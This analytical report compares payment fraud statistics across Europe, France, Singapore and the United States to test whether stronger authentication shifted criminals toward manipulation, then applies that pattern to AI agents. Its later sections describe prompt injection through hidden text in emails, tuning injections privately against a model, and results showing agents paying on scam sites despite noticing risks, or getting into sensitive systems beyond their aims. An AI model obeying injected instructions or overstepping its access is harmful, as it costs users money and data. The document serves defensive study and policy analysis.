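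Most transfer fraud involves manipulating the payer, but little card fraud does. Payment Expert reports that manipulation accounted for over half of transfer fraud by value in 2024, up sharply from a year earlier. It was the main type of transfer fraud in nearly all reporting countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). In Cyprus, manipulation made up 59% of fraudulent transfers, while 97% of card fraud was unauthorised, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

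Displacement would produce this pattern, but transfer fraud could always have looked this way. The figures start in 2022, after SCA took effect, and cover only countries with the rule. PwC Legal notes that the joint report also warns of incomplete and misclassified data.

The loss figures may point to one kind of misclassification. Users bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion in losses, or roughly €1.9 billion. If manipulation made up 60% of the €2.5 billion in transfer fraud, or €1.5 billion, and victims got none of it back, users would also have lost €0.4 billion on transfers that criminals ordered themselves. Banks must normally refund those transfers, so either manipulation was nearer 75% of transfer fraud or many banks refused refunds that the law required, as the EBA had found some doing.

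### Card payments that leave the area

European law doesn't require SCA when a cardholder pays a seller outside the EEA, and those sellers often don't use it. The EBA says card fraud was 17 times higher on these payments than on payments within the EEA. This is the closest thing to a comparison group in the European data, because the cards, banks and year are the same and only the seller's location differs. Similarly, Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the Bank of Italy, reports that 2% of Italian card transactions but a quarter of card fraud take place outside the EEA, which makes the fraud rate there about 16 times the rate inside.

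The ratio overstates the effect of SCA, because sellers outside the EEA differ in other ways. France publishes enough detail to separate some of them, in the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), the yearly report of a payment security body chaired by the Banque de France. Its fraud rates for French cards in 2025, as a share of the value spent, were:

| Type of transaction | In France | Rest of the EEA | Outside the EEA |
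|---|---|---|---|
| Remote payment | 0.072% | 0.227% | 0.622% |
| Payment in person | 0.008% | 0.018% | 0.141% |
| Cash withdrawal | 0.033% | 0.026% | 0.034% |

Remote payments to other EEA countries had three times the fraud rate of domestic ones, although SCA rules apply to both. Foreign sellers therefore attract more fraud even under the same rules. The fraud rate for remote payments outside the EEA was only 2.7 times the rate for those to other EEA countries. For in-person payments, it was nearly eight times as high, which online checks can't explain. The observatory blames terminals that still read the magnetic stripe or take an imprint of the card.

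Displacement can also inflate the ratio. Suppose Europeans spend €98 billion inside the area and €2 billion outside, and thieves take €98 million inside and €4 million outside, so the fraud rate outside is twice the rate inside. SCA then stops €60 million of the fraud inside, and thieves make up €10 million of that through fraud at sellers outside. The outside rate is now 18 times the inside rate, although fraud inside has fallen by only 61%. If no fraud had moved outside, the ratio would be about five.

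The French series shows no sign of such a shift. The fraud rate on payments outside the EEA fell from 0.533% in 2020 to 0.376% in 2025, or 29%. The rate on payments to the rest of the EEA fell from 0.429% to 0.164%, or 62%. Its largest drop, 40%, came in 2021, the first year after the extra time supervisors had allowed for online card purchases ran out. The outside rate fell only 11% that year. Better fraud-detection software would have helped reduce both rates, so the gap between the two declines is stronger evidence for SCA than the ratio of 17. That ratio may also be unstable, since riskcompliance.biz's *ECB and EBA publish joint report on payment fraud*, which covers the previous edition, gives it as ten.

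Comparing payments with and without SCA inside one country is less reliable, because firms choose which payments to exempt. On domestic online purchases in France, authenticated payments sent through 3-D Secure, the system that passes a buyer to their bank for checking, had a fraud rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.13% for payments that used neither 3-D Secure nor SCA. But exempt payments sent through 3-D Secure had a rate of only 0.03%. SCA doesn't cause fraud, so firms must be exempting payments that were already safer.

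This evidence supports only the first half of the displacement claim, that authentication keeps out thieves with stolen card details. Comparing domestic and cross-border transfers can't test the effect of authentication in the same way, because a payer who sends money abroad still logs in to a bank at home, which has to apply SCA. The fraud rate on French transfers was lowest for those leaving the EEA, at 0.0009%, against 0.0014% for domestic ones.

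### Manipulation in France

The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement states the displacement claim without hedging. Stronger technical protection, it says, changed how fraudsters work, and they now prefer to manipulate their victims. A typical fake bank adviser gets the customer to approve payments under the pretext of cancelling them. The figures for what the observatory calls manipulation fraud have nearly doubled in four years:

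| Year | Online banking transfers | Card payments with SCA | Total | Share of all payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €166m | €103m | €269m | 21.6% |
| 2022 | €216m | €124m | €340m | 28.5% |
| 2023 | €237m | €142m | €379m | 31.7% |
| 2024 | €244m | €140m | €384m | 32.1% |
| 2025 | €376m | €140m | €516m | 41.6% |

The total is only a proxy for customer deception because it includes all fraud on online banking transfers and on card payments that passed SCA. If a thief phishes a customer's login details and empties the account himself, the theft counts as manipulation in this measure but as remote banking fraud in Britain. The measure also leaves out fake sales, investment fraud and romance scams, which together with advance fee scams made up three quarters of British APP losses in 2025.

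In the table, manipulation fraud in France rose by €247 million between 2021 and 2025, while all other payment fraud fell by about €250 million. Total payment fraud was €1.241 billion in 2025, and the percentages imply that it was about €1.245 billion in 2021. Some of the fall in other fraud may reflect the decline of cheques, whose use by value has fallen 46% since 2020, rather than criminals switching methods. People who stole chequebooks from the post wouldn't obviously move to telephone fraud.

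As SCA spread to more card purchases, more card fraud was also counted in the manipulation column, even if criminals' methods stayed the same. The fraud sums and rates imply that authenticated card payments grew from about €86 billion in 2021 to about €175 billion in 2025. The fraud rate on these payments fell from 0.12% to 0.08%.

Online transfers account for most of the increase, and the deception is better documented for them. In 2025 transfer fraud of all kinds rose by €130 million, to €485 million. Diverted transfers, in which the victim sends money to a criminal's account believing the payment is legitimate, made up 61% of that total. They grew 62% in a year, which accounts for about €113 million of the €130 million rise.

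However, the jump came five years after SCA, and the value of instant transfers also more than doubled in 2025. These transfers accounted for €98 million of the €130 million. Fraud on them grew more slowly than their use, so the fraud rate fell from 0.046% to 0.041%. French customers moved to a faster kind of payment and fraud shifted to it too, which would probably have happened even without SCA.

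### Singapore

Singapore isn't subject to the European rules, but its banks have strengthened authentication too. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that the major retail banks no longer text one-time passcodes for card payments to customers who can approve them in the bank's app. Unlike Britain, Singapore also publishes the proportion of reported scams in which victims moved the money themselves, without the criminal controlling their account. This proportion is based on the number of cases, not the amount of money lost.

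The police give the share as 86.1% for the first half of 2024 and 78.8% a year later in the Singapore Police Force (2025) mid-year figures, and as 80.8% for the first half of 2026 in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Multiplying by the number of cases gives rough counts of each kind:

| First half of | Scam cases | Victim moved the money | Other cases | Total losses |
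|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26,563 | about 22,900 | about 3,700 | S$522.4m |
| 2025 | 19,644 | about 15,500 | about 4,200 | S$500.2m |
| 2026 | 16,821 | about 13,600 | about 3,200 | S$410.6m |

In Singapore, cases in which victims moved the money themselves fell by about 41% in two years, while other cases fell by about 13%. A shift from account takeover to tricked payments would have produced the reverse. But Singapore was also fighting scams with duties on online platforms, blocked phone lines, public education and, from December 2025, caning for scammers. These measures could easily have hidden any effect of bank security on criminals' choices.

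The earlier growth might fit the displacement claim better. Scam cases rose from 23,933 in 2021 to 51,501 in 2024, and losses rose from S$632.0 million to S$1,112.4 million. In 2024, scams that relied on malware declined, which the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* (2025) attributes largely to measures by the government, banks and phone companies. Victims moved the money themselves in 82.4% of that year's cases. Without the same share for 2021, these figures can't show whether cases where victims moved the money grew faster than the rest.

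Police descriptions of individual methods are more useful here than the totals. In the first half of 2026, phishing gangs posed as couriers, took victims' card details and had them approve a payment in their bank's app, supposedly for a small redelivery fee. Other criminals, who posed as officials, kept the same story but changed how the money reached them. In 2025 they sent victims to payment apps and cryptocurrency accounts, and by 2026 police were describing cash deposits and bags of valuables handed over in person.

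Some victims in Singapore refused to believe they were being scammed despite repeated advice from relatives and the authorities, according to Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*. A law in force since July 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict such a person's account. By February 2026 the police had done so 12 times.

### The United States

The United States has no general SCA rule, so it is the closest thing to a control group. Its main record of scams comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which collects reports from the public and asks how the victim paid.

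Reported fraud losses by bank transfer or payment nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024 in the United States, which had no law like Europe's to keep thieves out of bank accounts. They rose from $745.1 million in 2021 to $1.58 billion in 2022 and $1.86 billion in 2023 (The Daily Hodl, 2025), then to $2.09 billion in 2024, more than by any other method (Payments Dive, 2025). Bank transfers and cryptocurrency together accounted for about $3.5 billion in 2024 and over $4 billion in 2025, when losses by all methods reached a record $15.9 billion (AARP, 2026).

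Extra reporting doesn't explain the 2024 increase. The FTC says the number of fraud reports was stable, while the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. The number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more also rose sharply in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Reported losses are a fraction of real losses, so the trend is more informative than the total.

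Patty Hsue, an FTC official quoted in Quartz (2026), describes victims who "really think they are moving their money to protect it", which is the story Martin's caller told. Quartz also reports that losses to scams that began on social media have grown eightfold since 2020, to more than $2.1 billion. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, which uses separate figures, lists cryptocurrency investment fraud as the largest source of loss in 2025, at $7.2 billion. Cheap access to victims and payments that are hard to reverse seem to be enough to make scams grow quickly.

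The American figures therefore rule out the strong version of the displacement claim, in which scams grew because SCA left criminals with nothing better to do. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which SCA added to growth that was coming anyway. Three gaps stand in the way of testing that:

- American banks often ask for a second factor without a general law requiring it. The comparison is between countries with and without a rule, and the difference in actual security may be much smaller.
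- The FTC records how the money left, not who gave the order, so some of the bank transfers may be takeovers. Its figures give no separate series for takeovers that would show whether those were falling.
- Fraud gangs work across borders. If SCA drove some of them from European victims to American ones, part of the American growth would itself be displacement. Thieves skilled with stolen passwords would presumably have gone on using them in America, so a rise in takeovers there would be the sign to look for.

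### Growth rates side by side

Each country counts something different, so only the growth rates are worth comparing, and those only loosely.

| Country and measure | General SCA rule | 2021 to 2024 | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, APP losses | Yes | −17% | +5% | +19% |
| France, manipulation fraud | Yes | +43% | +1% | +34% |
| EEA, all transfer fraud | Yes | no figure | +24% | no figure |
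| Singapore, all scam losses | No, but banks tightened logins | +76% | +71% | −18% |
| United States, losses by bank transfer | No | +181% | +12% | no figure |

Of the countries compared, scam losses grew fastest from 2021 to 2024 in the United States, which has no SCA rule, and slowest in Britain, which has had one since 2019. This doesn't show that SCA holds scams back, because Britain had also introduced name checks and refunds, and its figures start from the lockdown peak. Had British APP losses grown at the American rate, they would have reached about £1.6 billion in 2024 instead of £484.0 million, a gap probably too large for login checks alone to explain.

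In 2024 alone, the order partly reverses, with European transfer fraud growing twice as fast as American losses. At the American rate, European transfer fraud would have reached about €2.27 billion, about €230 million less than the actual total. Someone who believes in displacement could attribute that difference to SCA, but would need to explain why criminals waited until the rule had been in force for more than four years.

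## What the pattern predicts for AI agents behind holds and confirmations

An AI agent can pay a bill, buy a van, send an email or delete a folder of photographs while its user does something else. In November 2026 Meta launched one in Britain called Muse, which it says can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports that users had downloaded it more than 10 million times since its American launch in September. *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026), the payment company GoCardless' account of its own trial, describes a live British bank payment in September 2026. A donor to the food bank charity Trussell could set up a Direct Debit by chatting to an agent, then confirm it in a checkout inside the chat window.

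That last step is a confirmation, a request that a person approve a specific action before it happens. A hold is a set delay before an ordered action takes effect, during which the user can cancel it. Both can also be used outside payments. For example, an email program can keep a message in the outbox for ten minutes, and a storage service can wait a month before erasing a file.

Agents need holds and confirmations because they read web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote. A language model receives this material as the same kind of text as its user's request, and it may follow an instruction in it as if the user had given it. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting hostile instructions in text that an agent will read.

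Suppose Joan asks her agent to pay the invoices in her inbox. One email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to transfer £2,000 to a stranger, and the agent makes the transfer. Joan's agent has been hijacked, meaning that it carries out an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. This corresponds to account takeover, since someone else is giving orders through Joan's account.

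Martin asks his agent to find him a van. The agent finds an advert for a van that doesn't exist, backed by invented reviews, and recommends it. Martin approves the payment. This is a deceived approval, in which the right person or agent really consents, but does so because of false beliefs an attacker planted. It corresponds to an APP scam.

You can sort most cases by asking whether the action would serve the user if everything the attacker wrote were true. Martin would be content with his purchase if the van existed, but no fact about the world would make Joan's £2,000 transfer part of paying her invoices. Some cases fall in between, such as an email falsely claiming that Joan has already agreed to a payment, because the lie is about her own instructions. Incident counts will depend on how people classify such cases, just as British scam figures depend on how banks classify fraud in which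 a customer was talked into giving up a passcode.

The match with account takeover is also imperfect. SCA stopped Joan's original thief because he didn't have her phone, but a hijacked agent already has access to her account with her permission, so another identity check doesn't help. A hold or a confirmation is useful because it gives Joan the chance to say whether she ordered the payment.

### Why the shift could repeat

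When a confirmation interrupts the hijacked agent, Joan sees £2,000 going to a name she doesn't know, and she needs no expertise to refuse. But the same kind of screen shows Martin the van he asked for at a price he expected, which makes the fake van look more legitimate. Attackers who keep losing hijacked payments therefore have a reason to write requests that the agent or its user will believe.

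People who attack AI agents could also change methods more easily than bank thieves could. Someone who robs accounts with stolen passwords may be bad at tricking people by phone, and in the earlier model of the criminal's choice, such people give up. Attackers who plant hidden instructions in web pages already know how to get text in front of agents, so they only have to replace the instructions with a false offer, which a language model can write. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board requested, Mills (2026) expects AI to make fraud faster, cheaper and more persuasive by 2030.

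The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that European reports describe fraudsters manipulating users into starting payments rather than attacking authentication. It warns that this risk may grow faster with agents unless firms set limits, monitor what agents do, and can stop them or require a further check.

Attackers will probably have many approvals to target. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. As long as that holds, most shopping agents will ask for approval before they buy.

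This argument rests on incentives, and the payments evidence for it is mixed. In Britain, takeovers and scams tended to move together after the SCA deadline, and the biggest jump in French manipulation fraud came years later. Expecting attackers who target AI agents to switch tactics within months assumes they will react faster than bank fraudsters seem to have. Switching is easy, which is a fair reason to expect this, but nobody has yet observed it.

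### Why most of the gain could survive

Even if attackers switch, they may recover only a little of what they lost. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that every successful attack costs the victim the same amount.

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 hijack attempts, of which 50 succeed, and 1,000 deceptive offers, of which agents and users approve 20. Providers then introduce a hold on payments. It catches 45 of the 50 hijacks because users see payments they never ordered. It catches only two of the 20 deceptions, perhaps when a bad review appears before the hold ends.

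| Situation | Successful hijacks | Successful deceptions | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 50 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 70 |
| Hold, and nobody switches | 5 of 1,000 | 18 of 1,000 | 23 |
| Hold, and every hijacker switches | none | 36 of 2,000 | 36 |
| Hold, every hijacker switches, and 3.5% of offers succeed | none | 70 of 2,000 | 70 |

The hold prevents 47 of the 70 losses, but 13 return if attackers switch completely. To steal as much as before the hold, attackers would have to raise their success rate from 1.8% to 3.5%, make about 3,900 offers instead of 2,000, or steal nearly twice as much each time.

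More offers may be the easiest of these, because a fake advert takes almost no effort to copy. But a deceptive offer has to match something the user wants. Hidden text ordering a transfer can work on any agent that opens the email, while the van advert can work only if the user is looking for a van. That limits how many useful attempts a deceiver can make.

The same limit applies to the sum. A hijacker can try to empty the account, but Martin will not approve £20,000 for an old van. The payments evidence supports this argument only modestly, because the average APP scam took nearly as much as the average case of remote banking fraud. UK Finance's figures for 2025 work out at about £2,300 and £2,800 respectively. Fraudsters posing as investment advisers can persuade people to want something expensive.

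Complete switching would also be unusual, judging by chip and PIN and the criminologists' reviews. If half the hijackers in the example gave up, the rest would make 500 extra offers, and total losses would be 27.

Users could still end up worse off, as with bank fraud, if banks refund hijacked payments but not deceived ones. Before the hold, users bear 20 losses and banks bear 50. Once attackers have switched completely to deception, users bear all 36. Users' losses nearly double even though total losses fall by almost half. Whether this happens depends on how the law classifies payments by agents, which is unsettled.

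### Where agents differ from bank customers

Some people will reject both forecasts because they think bank customers are a poor model for agents. Customers and agents do differ in several ways, but the differences don't all favour the same side.

Martin's telephone caller had to fool only Martin, but whoever is selling the fake van has to fool his agent as well. If the agent recommends 10% of fake offers and Martin approves 20% of those, 2% succeed, which is the rate in the example. If he trusts the agent and approves 90% of them, 9% succeed. A second check adds little protection unless the person making it examines the offer himself.

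It is harder for Martin to check the sale himself when he sees only the agent's summary. "Van, £2,000, good reviews" leaves out the seller's refusal to let anyone view the van, which Martin might have noticed on the marketplace site. But the seller can't ring Martin, hurry him or coach him on what to tell his bank. Agents could therefore make scams that depend on pressure harder and scams that depend on appearances easier. The second group, mainly fake sales and fake investments, is already the one that grew fastest in Britain.

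Copies of the same model tend to respond to the same text in similar ways, whereas people fall for different lies. An attacker can pay for access to a popular model, try a thousand adverts on it in private and publish the one that works. Mills warns that reliance on similar models could create correlated behaviour and common points of failure across the financial system.

This could quickly undo the gain in the example. Suppose attackers find an advert that deceives one model 80% of the time, while their other offers still succeed 1.8% of the time. If 44 of the 2,000 offers reach agents built on that model, losses return to about 70. Shared weaknesses also help defenders, since a provider that finds the advert can change every copy of the model at once. British banks, by contrast, have had to teach millions of customers one by one that no bank moves savings to a "safe account". Losses therefore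 depend heavily on how long a successful trick stays undiscovered.

Agents can also do tedious checks that people skip. For each of 40 van sellers, an agent could look up the company's registration, compare its name with the bank account and search for the same photographs in older adverts, and it would check the fortieth as thoroughly as the first. A person who has to approve 40 actions a day will soon stop reading the requests. But these checks, like name checks on bank transfers, pass a seller whose false details match each other. An attacker who knows which sources agents consult can plant false details there.

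The analogy fails most clearly for attackers who don't want money. The earlier model assumes a thief who will take anyone's cash by whichever method pays best. A competitor who wants one firm's customer list gains nothing by stealing money from someone else. If a hold blocks his hidden instruction telling the agent to email him the list, he will look for another way to get it, perhaps by posing as the firm's new auditor and asking an employee to approve sending it. This change of method with the same target is a kind of displacement that would not show up in loss figures in pounds.

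Banks occasionally recover stolen money, but nobody can take back a list that a stranger has copied, so a hold protects the firm only until the email goes out. With deleted files, the user can still restore them from a backup weeks later.

Some harm involves no attacker, and fraud statistics have no category for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that agents without safeguards such as strict access controls have got into sensitive systems while pursuing legitimate aims.

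These differences make the size of any shift very hard to predict from payments, but they have less effect on the prediction of its direction. Asking a user "did you order this?" will work better on actions she never wanted than on actions she was tricked into wanting, whether she was tricked by phone or through an agent. Experiments are needed to measure how often the tricks succeed.

### What a signed approval proves

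A digital signature on each approval is one proposed defence. Google Cloud announced an open standard for this, the Agent Payments Protocol. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, sets out how a purchase works when the user is present. Applied to Martin's van, the steps are:

1. The seller sends Martin's agent a checkout, a digitally signed statement of the goods and the price.
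2. The agent prepares two documents called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each refers to the checkout through a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout's text that changes if anyone alters the text.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the mandates to Martin and collects his signature. It has to run on ordinary, predictable software, with no language model involved.
4. The firm that holds Martin's payment details checks the payment mandate before it releases them. The seller checks the purchase mandate before completing the sale.

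This extends SCA's dynamic linking, which covers the amount and the payee, to the goods. It should work well against hijacking. An agent that swaps the payee after Martin signs will fail the checks, and one that tries to make a new payment has to show it on a screen it doesn't control. The design fits AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, which assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

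Martin can also give permission in advance. He signs an "open" mandate with limits, such as any van up to £2,000 this week, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The seller and the payment firms then check that the purchase falls within his limits.

The purchase of the fake van would go through under both arrangements. The seller's signature shows that nobody changed the offer on its way to Martin, but a fraudster can sign a false offer. Martin's signature shows that he approved the purchase, or the limits that allowed it. Neither signature shows that the van exists, that the reviews are genuine or why the agent picked this seller. According to its introductory page, AP2 provides proof of the user's intent, and that proof would be accurate here because Martin did intend to buy the van.

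The designers' list of threats includes "manipulated discovery", in which injected text steers an agent towards malicious products. They argue that the user's limits cap the damage even when the agent chooses badly. This is a sensible aim, but a hijacked agent might use one open mandate to sign several purchases. The specification forbids this, but a hijacked agent may ignore the rule. Payment firms are allowed to reject the duplicates, but they don't have to. If three sellers were each paid £2,000 before anyone noticed, Martin would lose £6,000 despite his £2,000 limit.

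The proof of Martin's approval can also be weaker than it sounds. When the user is present, the specification lets the firms checking a signature rely on either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers. If they rely on the list, they are trusting the provider's claim that Martin approved.

In a dispute, the signed documents can be evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That would help Joan, because a payment outside her limits would be obvious. It might hurt Martin, because a bank that already treats a passed SCA check as consent would have stronger evidence for refusing him. AP2 leaves dispute handling to others.

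### Whether a deceived agent's payment is authorised

Under British law, the test is whether the payer consented in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. For agents, that test gives fairly clear answers in some cases and none in others. The last column is an interpretation that no court or regulator has endorsed.

| What happened | Did the user consent? |
|---|---|
| Martin's agent recommends the fake van, and he approves the payment on his phone | Yes, because he followed the procedure and his reasons don't matter |
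| Joan allows her agent to pay bills under £500, and a hijacker makes it send £2,000 | Almost certainly not |
| Martin lets his agent buy any van under £2,000, and it buys the fake one without asking him | Probably, if his bank had agreed to treat the agent's orders as his |
| Joan lets her agent spend £100 a week, and hidden text makes it buy a worthless £90 phone case | Unclear, because the payment was within her limits but the attacker chose it |

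If Joan didn't authorise the £90 payment, her bank normally has to refund it. If she did, she has to rely on another rule, such as compulsory reimbursement for scams. It isn't clear how the reimbursement rule's standard of caution would apply if her agent received the bank's warning and never showed it to her.

The law firm Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* explains that the old categories fit badly because an agent's payment results from a system interpreting a standing set of objectives, whereas previously a person reviewed a single transaction and clicked "confirm". In February 2026, Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* said there was no specific guidance on liability when an agent helps to start a payment.

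HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that the payment rules predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments*, and the UK government has promised more detail afterwards.

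In March, the FCA said it would consider whether regulation has to change to support payments by agents, Payment Expert (2026) reported. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which the FCA published on 24 November, leaves the immediate decision to firms. According to Infosecurity Magazine, firms should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent and what liabilities they would take on. The regulator also told consumers to find out what protections, if any, they have when something goes wrong, CNA reported.

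Four British regulators, including the FCA, also issued a joint statement. As Lewis Silkin summarises it, businesses should think about how consumers give an agent permission to act, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. Mills expects questions of consent, accountability and redress to become harder as people hand over more decisions. In his consumer research, about 26% of participants trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes to recourse wouldn't apply.

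The current EU directive, PSD2, also requires the payer's consent but doesn't prescribe how the payer must give it, according to the law firm Ashurst. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. By that standard, Martin's standing permission to buy any van looks weak, because he never chose the payee.

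Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, conclude that existing legal institutions only partly address the risks of payment agents. They want the EU to list payments by these agents as a high-risk use under its AI Act. EU lawmakers have provisionally agreed a new payments directive and regulation, but no EU regulator appears to have said in 2026 whether a payment by a deceived agent is authorised.

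### What the forecasts would look like in incident records

Records of attacks on agents could eventually show which forecast is right. After a provider introduces a hold, each would leave a different trace:

| Forecast | Hijacked actions | Deceived approvals | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shift repeats | Fall sharply | Rise soon afterwards by almost as much, or more | Return towards the old level |
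| The shift is partial | Fall sharply | Rise by much less than hijacks fell | Stay well below the old level |
| The analogy misleads | Fall for some models and not others | Come in bursts that hit users of one model | Jump about, with data theft and deletion growing beside payment fraud |

As with bank fraud, the share of losses from deception would be a poor guide to whether attackers have changed methods. In the worked example, it rises from 29% before the hold to 78% afterwards, even if no attacker changes method.

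Counting attempts matters as much as counting losses. If hijackers switch methods, the number of hidden instructions in emails and web pages should fall too. If it doesn't, they are still trying and failing, as seems to have happened with British bank takeovers after 2022. The strongest evidence of a switch would be a link between the two kinds of fraud, such as a bank account that received hijacked payments in March and payments for fake vans in May.

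The gaps in the British payment figures show that the records should also start before a control takes effect and give the date of each attack as well as the date someone reported it. Agent providers could improve on the banks by introducing holds for some users before others and publishing the results for both groups, although attackers might move to the users without holds.

Each record would also have to include what the attacker wrote, what the agent showed the user and what the user approved. If it included only "user approved: yes", a case in which a hijacked agent showed the user a misleading summary would be put in the same category as Martin's van. According to Lewis Silkin, some respondents to the regulators' work on AI and consumers called for traceable logs of what agents do. Signed mandates could supply part of such a log.

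The FCA confirmed in October that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Blocked hijacks could count as near-misses, and reports of them would provide the missing figures on attempts. But an agent's £90 purchase of a worthless phone case is unlikely to count as significant, even if the same hidden text made agents buy one for 10,000 people who all used different banks.

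## Tests of deceived agents and deceived approvers

Until providers keep such records, the forecasts have to rest mostly on experiments. Researchers have tested the people who approve agents' actions and the agents that judge sellers, but usually in separate studies, with language models or the researchers themselves playing the criminals.

### How closely people check

The forecasts of a full or partial shift both assume that asking a person to confirm an action stops most hijacked actions. In the largest test of that assumption, most people approved the dangerous action.

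The test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask permission before it runs a command, and its users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

In one experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers some coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

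In the worked example, the hold caught 45 of 50 hijacks. If it caught 13.6%, it would stop about seven. Hidden instructions would then succeed in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 1.8% for false offers, so attackers would have little reason to switch to false offers.

Payment confirmations may do better than this. The testers had nothing at stake, and a line of code is harder to read than a name and a sum of money. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with software. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they read some requests more carefully. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger.

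Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these requests off. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described "approval fatigue".

Smaller studies have looked at why supervisors miss problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that their oversight often lapsed without their knowing it. In a second study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had a hidden flaw. The hidden flaw is most like Martin's fake van, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

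Supervision worked better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied people watching agents use web pages with dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they also followed the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page, where there might be a clue that a seller was dishonest. This modestly supports the idea that supervisors catch unwanted actions more easily than deceptive ones.

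### When software does the checking

Anthropic's alternative to human approval is a classifier, a program that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, nearly the same share that the hold caught in the worked example. A classifier may therefore be strong enough to push attackers away from hijacking, even if approval by tired users isn't.

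The classifier checks whether an action is harmful and whether it matches what the user wanted. Buying a van is an ordinary purchase that Martin did want, so such a check probably wouldn't block it. If providers rely on such checks, the shift from account takeover to tricked payments should repeat with AI agents. This is an inference from the classifier's design, since the experiment included no deceptive offers.

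Some newer models also resist hidden commands without any separate check. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the classifier on. With no added safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's own automatic review and 19.03% with full access. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and a criminal could tune new ones on the model they were targeting. This variation between models fits the forecast that the analogy misleads.

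### Agents on scam websites

Scam websites written for human victims also work on agents. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites as safe local copies and gave agents ordinary requests to carry out there, such as booking a rental. An agent was counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying. Every scam site showed a sign of the fraud before that point. The researchers also built 53 honest sites to identify agents that refuse everything.

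| Model | Went ahead on scam sites | Recognised the scam when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% |

The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, which a thief needs for an account takeover. This is the strongest laboratory evidence that attackers would gain by switching from account takeover to tricked payments, although the study gave attackers no chance to switch.

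The 28% rate is also high compared with the worked example, where losses returned to their old level once 3.5% of false offers succeeded. If agents paid without asking their users, an attacker could reach 3.5% even if only one false offer in eight went to an agent whose user wanted something similar. Wu and colleagues placed each agent directly on the scam site, so their study doesn't measure how often false offers reach such agents.

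Fake reviews and trust seals don't seem to explain the failures. When the researchers removed them, the agents fell for slightly more scams, though the difference could be chance. More often, the agents accepted bad terms. In 45% of the cases where an agent went ahead, it had mentioned a specific risk on the site. One agent questioned a rental deposit that went to a private individual and, according to the site, would not count towards the rent, but still paid it.

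Of the agents that voiced a concern but still went ahead, about nine in ten cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Martin's standing permission to buy any van up to £2,000 could have the same effect, though stating a budget made no clear difference in the tests.

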